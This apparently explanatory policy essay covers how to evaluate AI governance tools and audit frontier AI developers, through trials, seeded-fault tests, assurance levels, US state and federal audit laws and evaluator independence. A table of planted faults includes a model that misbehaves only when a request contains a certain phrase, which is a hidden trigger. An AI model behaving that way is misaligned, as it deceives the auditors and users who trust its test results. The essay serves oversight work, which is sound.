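Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education and medicine, which have long had to test changes in busy schools and hospitals. The most reliable of these methods is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. The Gujarat pollution trial showed that a regulator can test audits this way and measure the effect on chimney emissions.

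An organisation that can't withhold a tool can introduce it in stages. Suppose a government wants 40 teams to use a new fairness tool but can train only 10 teams each quarter. If it draws the order by lot, the 30 teams still waiting are the comparison group in the first quarter, the remaining 20 in the second and the last 10 in the third. Every team gets the tool within a year. If a new law makes teams more careful, it affects both groups, so the evaluators won't mistake its effect for the tool's.

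If a lottery didn't decide which teams got the tool, evaluators can compare the changes in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals falls from 10% to 6% in teams that adopted a tool, and from 9% to 7% in teams that did not. The adopters improved by four percentage points, but they would probably have improved by two anyway, so the estimated effect is two points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is doubtful if the keenest teams volunteered. Raji and Buolamwini could have made this calculation if someone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017.

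Another approach is to compare projects just above and just below a cut-off score. Canadian projects just above the threshold for level 2 need a peer review, while those just below it do not. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the reviews work, the projects just above the threshold should have fewer faults later. However, staff can adjust their answers to stay below the threshold, which would make the groups different from the start. Canada has also published too few assessments for such a study.

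All of these designs need a fair number of systems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of systems with serious faults, evaluators would need about 80 systems in each group, and more if systems built by the same team tend to share faults. They also have to watch for leakage, in which teams waiting for the tool borrow it from colleagues, making its effect look smaller. If the software changes during the study, the evaluators should record which version each team used.

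Before the study starts, the evaluators should write down the main outcome and how and when they will measure it. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them. Amsterdam's written aims included fewer investigations, so officials could not easily present an increase as a success.

Counting the faults each team reports can make a good tool look bad, because a team with a better test will find and report more faults even if its systems have no more than anyone else's. Someone outside the teams should therefore examine the systems from both groups without knowing which team used the tool. To measure effects on people, it would be better to have experts review a random sample of decisions from each group than to count successful appeals, since many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

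Such studies cost money. Berman and colleagues, who have built tools themselves, accept that focusing too narrowly on evaluation could discourage new ones. A university team with a free checklist can't reasonably be expected to run a trial in 160 systems. A government that makes a tool compulsory is better placed to run one, since it already decides which departments start first and can ask them for their records. Choosing the order at random would add almost nothing to the cost of introducing the tool, and most of the extra money would go on measuring the outcomes.

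## Setting up independent evaluation

A randomised trial can show whether a tool improves AI systems, but it is expensive. Before paying for one, a government can check whether the tool misses most faults by running it on systems whose faults the evaluators already know.

### Managing tools as a cycle

Kaye and Dixon propose managing governance tools with plan-do-check-act, a cycle from industrial quality control. A tool's publisher would plan what the tool should find, run it, check the results against the plan, and act on them by correcting, restricting or withdrawing the tool.

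They also want governments to review a tool before recommending it, prevent conflicts of interest, and confirm that the tool can do what the policy needs. For tool catalogues, they suggest adapting an early OECD framework so that publishers screen tools more carefully. The OECD has since improved some of its descriptions, but it still doesn't endorse the tools it lists.

NIST is updating its AI Risk Management Framework, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. NIST would also be a good candidate to test governance tools, since it has long measured the error rates of face recognition software and published the results.

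### A test with planted faults

A seeded fault is a known defect that evaluators place in a test system. A test that uses seeded faults has six steps:

1. **State the claim.** Write down which faults the tool should find, in which kind of system, and how many errors are acceptable.
2. **Seed the faults.** Prepare some systems with faults and some without, and don't tell the people running the tool which is which.
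3. **Count both kinds of error.** Record the faults the tool missed and the sound systems it flagged.
4. **Repeat the test with other assessors.**
5. **Publish the results,** including the failures.
6. **Retest after changes** to the tool or to the systems it assesses.

Suppose a government wants to test a fairness tool for hiring software. It decides that the tool should catch at least 80% of faulty models and wrongly flag no more than 10% of sound ones. The evaluators build 100 models and plant a fault in half of them.

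| Type of model | Number | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Selects far fewer women than men | 20 | 19 |
| Disadvantages only one combination of race and sex | 15 | 6 |
| Looks fair because some rejected applicants are missing from the data | 15 | 5 |
| **All faulty models** | **50** | **30 (60%)** |
| Sound models | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The tool fails the first requirement. The 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%, so even the upper end is below 80%. It meets the second requirement in this sample, but the interval for false alarms runs from 4% to 21%, so the evaluators would need to test it on additional sound models to be confident in that result.

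These are the same rates as in the earlier example, where 30% of an agency's systems were faulty and a system that passed had a 16% chance of being faulty. Across the two intervals, that chance could be anywhere from 11% to 23%.

The overall catch rate also depends on which faults the evaluators plant. If they had planted 40 faults of the first type and five of each of the others, the same tool would have caught about 83% and met the requirement. A vendor that designs its own test can therefore get a high score by planting mostly easy faults. The report should give a separate catch rate for each type, and someone other than the vendor should choose the mix of faults.

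The share of the tool's warnings that are correct can also mislead, because half of the test models were faulty. In the test, 30 of 35 warnings (86%) were correct. If only 5% of real systems were faulty, that share would fall to 24%.

Planted faults can also help evaluators estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a tool finds 20 of the 25 faults planted in a large system, along with eight that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tool found about 80% of both, so the system had about 10 natural faults and two remain. Natural faults are often harder to find, because nobody designed them to be recognisable, so the true number may be higher. Evaluators can make a test more realistic by planting faults copied from documented failures, such as the bias by nationality in Amsterdam's first welfare model.

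The same approach works for tools that don't examine a model directly:

| What the evaluators test | What they plant | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire | An appendix in the project file shows that staff will also use the system to cut benefits | The assessor gives the project a low risk level |
| A bias audit | The applicant list lacks several hundred rejected women | The auditor reports a ratio without asking about them |
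| A privacy test | A model has memorised a few patients' records | The test reports no leak |
| A safety test | A model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase | The testers pass the model |

### Repeating, publishing and retesting

A second team should run the tool on the same 100 models without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the second team catches 24 of the 50 faulty models, including 20 that the first team also caught. The tool's results then depend on who uses it, which suggests that the instructions need work. But the two teams together caught 34 faulty models, or 68%, so an agency that can't get a better tool could catch more faults by having two teams use this one, though it would also have to accept more false alarms.

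If evaluators published every test case, vendors could adjust their tools to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting audit criteria from this kind of gaming. Evaluators could publish the claim, the types of fault and all the error rates, but keep some test cases secret for the next round and release each case once they stop using it.

When the vendor releases a new version, the evaluators should compare it with the old one case by case. If the new version catches 32 faulty models instead of 30, it might catch the same 30 plus two more, or it might catch eight new ones and miss six that the old version caught. An agency that relied on the old version to catch those six would want to know that the new one misses them.

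### The test of Carnegie Mellon's prototype

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested their own assessment method on two real AI systems. The prototype by Kim and colleagues has four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for each of those people
- a rubric for rating both the work and its results against good practice
- a template for the final report, including recommended improvements

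The researchers applied the method to a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They then interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, that people can use it in quite different organisations, and that it finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

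This is more testing than most such methods get, but it does not produce a catch rate. Nobody had a complete list of the faults in the two systems, the researchers were using their own method, and the experts could give only an outside impression of it. Two systems is also a very small sample. Even if the method had caught a serious fault in both, a method that catches only 22% of faulty systems would do the same about one time in 20. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

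A next step could be to test whether outside assessors notice contradictions planted in prepared case files. In one file, a manager might say in an interview that staff carefully review every refusal, while the computer log shows they spend four seconds on each.

### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Evaluating a company is harder than evaluating a tool, because the company can influence what the evaluators see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments of frontier models rely on public information and products. Developers who give evaluators more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the evaluators publish.

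The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
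| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a company with a favourable AAL-1 audit could be hiding worse practices than one with a critical AAL-2 audit. Since AAL-4 is not yet feasible, no audit available today can rule out serious deception by the developer.

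*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how a company uses its models internally, since a model can cause harm before its release. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if any assumption stopped being true. For example, if an audit assumed that a filter checked every request, and the company then turned it off for some customers, the finding would expire that day, even if the next audit was 11 months away.

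The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's accounts despite the risk of its own collapse, which is a reason to have someone check auditors beforehand. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, draws a more optimistic lesson from the scandal, pointing out that auditors stake their reputations on their work and that Andersen did collapse as a result.

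*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI. These contributors know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposal.

### What outside assessments are for

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a company facing a lawsuit might present a favourable audit as proof that it had been careful, even if the auditor never examined the kind of harm in question. The article also warns that assessors may overlook the most important sources of risk and neglect the harms that affect people most. According to the article, New York City's hiring law was too narrow in scope to change employers'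 behaviour much.

To be effective, an assessment has to cover the right risks, include the harms people actually suffer, have consequences for the company, and use tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both articles and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, has argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

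The industry sees outside assessment more as an addition to its own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes several uses for it. Outsiders can test a developer's safety conclusion with a different method. They can also "supplement" the developer's staff by designing tests in a specialised field or helping during busy periods. This second role mostly doesn't involve evaluating the developer's claims. The Forum says the right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, how the developer will release it and how much expertise the developer already has.

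This flexibility makes practical sense. A company with no biologists should hire some before testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But if the developer chooses the mix, it also chooses how much outsiders can check. When a company says that third parties assessed its model, readers should ask whether those third parties were able to contradict the company.

### State laws on auditing frontier developers

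Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that build frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

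| State measure | What it does about audits |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers must disclose safety information, but don't need an audit |
| California SB 813 | A state agency brings together working groups to set standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | The state creates a registry of AI auditors, and nobody outside it may offer or conduct an AI audit |
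| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies how to license auditors |

The Illinois law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, which requires the developer to write and follow its own safety framework. If that framework sets a low standard, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer meets it, so readers of an Illinois audit should also read the framework.

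The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only the larger developers have the full set of duties, including the audit. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but a dangerous model will fall below it if the developer finds a way to train it with few enough calculations.

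California's SB 53 was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that under this approach companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state's lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

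The registry should keep out unqualified firms, but if the state interprets "AI audit" broadly, the ban on unregistered auditors could also affect academics who investigate a system without the company's permission. Such academics produced much of the evidence about New York City's hiring audits.

The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models. The European Commission has published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

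### Federal bills and the White House accord

No US federal law requires outside audits of frontier models. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

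- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. The accord asks each company for four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. Trump called the accord morally binding and said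 that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some in early December.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
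| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had examined anything. In January, a company's statement that it has an independent auditor will therefore be weak evidence that any auditing has taken place.

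The accord also doesn't define who can be an auditor or what makes one independent. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, objects that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her examples include a firm that audits controls it helped to design, and an audit too narrow to cover the main risks (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but an unaccredited evaluator could ask for most of the same requirements.

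### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law that would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. An evaluator who works at the company can see problems that an annual audit would miss, such as when a company uses a powerful new model internally for months before releasing it, or quietly relaxes a safeguard between audits. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants for similar reasons.

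Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things the company's way, or hope to work there, which is one form of capture. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a related criticism of outside evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. In an imaginary example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating it, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

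Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's rules have gaps that such a person could use. They don't cover recent jobs, past consulting work or pending job offers, and they let donors keep stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. The rules also can't remove an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will mean no access next time. People do move between these jobs. For example, two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, although that doesn't show that either softened anything.

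*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Waiting periods would make auditors harder to find, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked at AI companies. Rotating evaluators between companies would also help, and would let the evaluators compare practices.

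Evaluators also vary in how much they depend on access. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research agreed that the tension was concerning, but added that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence because it doesn't depend on them much. An evaluator who works only inside one company would lose their job if they lost access, unless a public body employed them and could send them elsewhere.

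David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used "regulatory capture" in a different sense when he criticised Amodei's plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. One answer is to limit the expensive duties to the largest developers, as Illinois does. Even so, the companies that help write the rules could influence what the evaluators are allowed to examine.

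A further problem is redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication. Some redaction is necessary, because a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But a company that controls the redactions could also remove embarrassing findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow shortened or redacted public versions while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text. That protects the public only if one of those readers is willing to act. It would be safer for the evaluator to write the public summary, state how many findings are missing from it, and confirm that the missing parts don't change the conclusion.

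### Who has to prove what

Testing can leave the public with the burden of proof. If a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, outsiders have to produce the evidence, even though the company has the model, the data and most of the experts. Under such a rule, the company can release a model with dangers that testers didn't find in time.

Suppose companies want to release 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. If evaluators must prove that a model is dangerous to block its release, and they manage this for 12 of the 20, the other eight reach the public. Suppose instead that companies must show that each model is safe enough, and they do this for 56 of the 80 acceptable models and, by mistake, for one dangerous one. Then one dangerous model reaches the public instead of eight, but 24 acceptable ones have to wait.

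The better rule depends on how bad the harm would be and how much people lose by waiting. For a model that recommends films, the first rule is probably enough. For one that might help someone make a biological weapon, the eight releases could do far more harm than the 24 delays. A legislature could use both rules, moving the burden to the developer once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

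The accord does not shift the burden of proof to the developer, since it does not require a company to hold back a model after an unfavourable audit. The MONITOR Act would shift that burden. The EU's conformity assessment formally does so too, but in most areas the provider judges its own evidence, which makes the burden much lighter.

### Comparing the options

The proposals differ most in who controls the evaluator and what happens after a bad result.

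| Option | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sees the evidence | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | The auditor, who reports to a committee of the board | The company |
| Illinois law | The company | The company | The auditor, with some results published | The state, if the company breaks the law |
| Clearinghouse | A central body | The central body decides who is eligible | The evaluator | Whoever requires the evaluation |
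| Government evaluators inside companies | Probably the government | The government | The evaluators and their agency | A regulator |
| Approval before release | The government, or companies through fees | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently depend on tests by AI companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen.

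Developers can pay for an evaluation without controlling it. Each could contribute to a common fund, and the clearinghouse could randomly assign evaluators who have no conflict of interest, much as in the Gujarat pollution trial. The US government could add this to the accord fairly easily, because the six companies have already agreed to pay for auditors.

A better auditor won't help much if nobody has to respond to the findings, and the Belfer Center's researchers found few documented responses. Of the options in the table, approval before release gives a regulator the most power to insist on a response. But it requires staff who can judge the evidence, and New York City's regulator admitted it lacked that expertise even for hiring software.

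A regulator can also test auditors with planted faults, as it would test a tool. It could have a developer give its auditor a model with a hidden defect, or records with one safety incident removed, and tell the auditor only afterwards. The tests would have to run on isolated computers, and the auditor would have to agree in advance that they might happen. After 20 or 30 tests across different firms, the regulator would have a rough idea of how often auditors miss a serious fault and which firms should not be doing the work.
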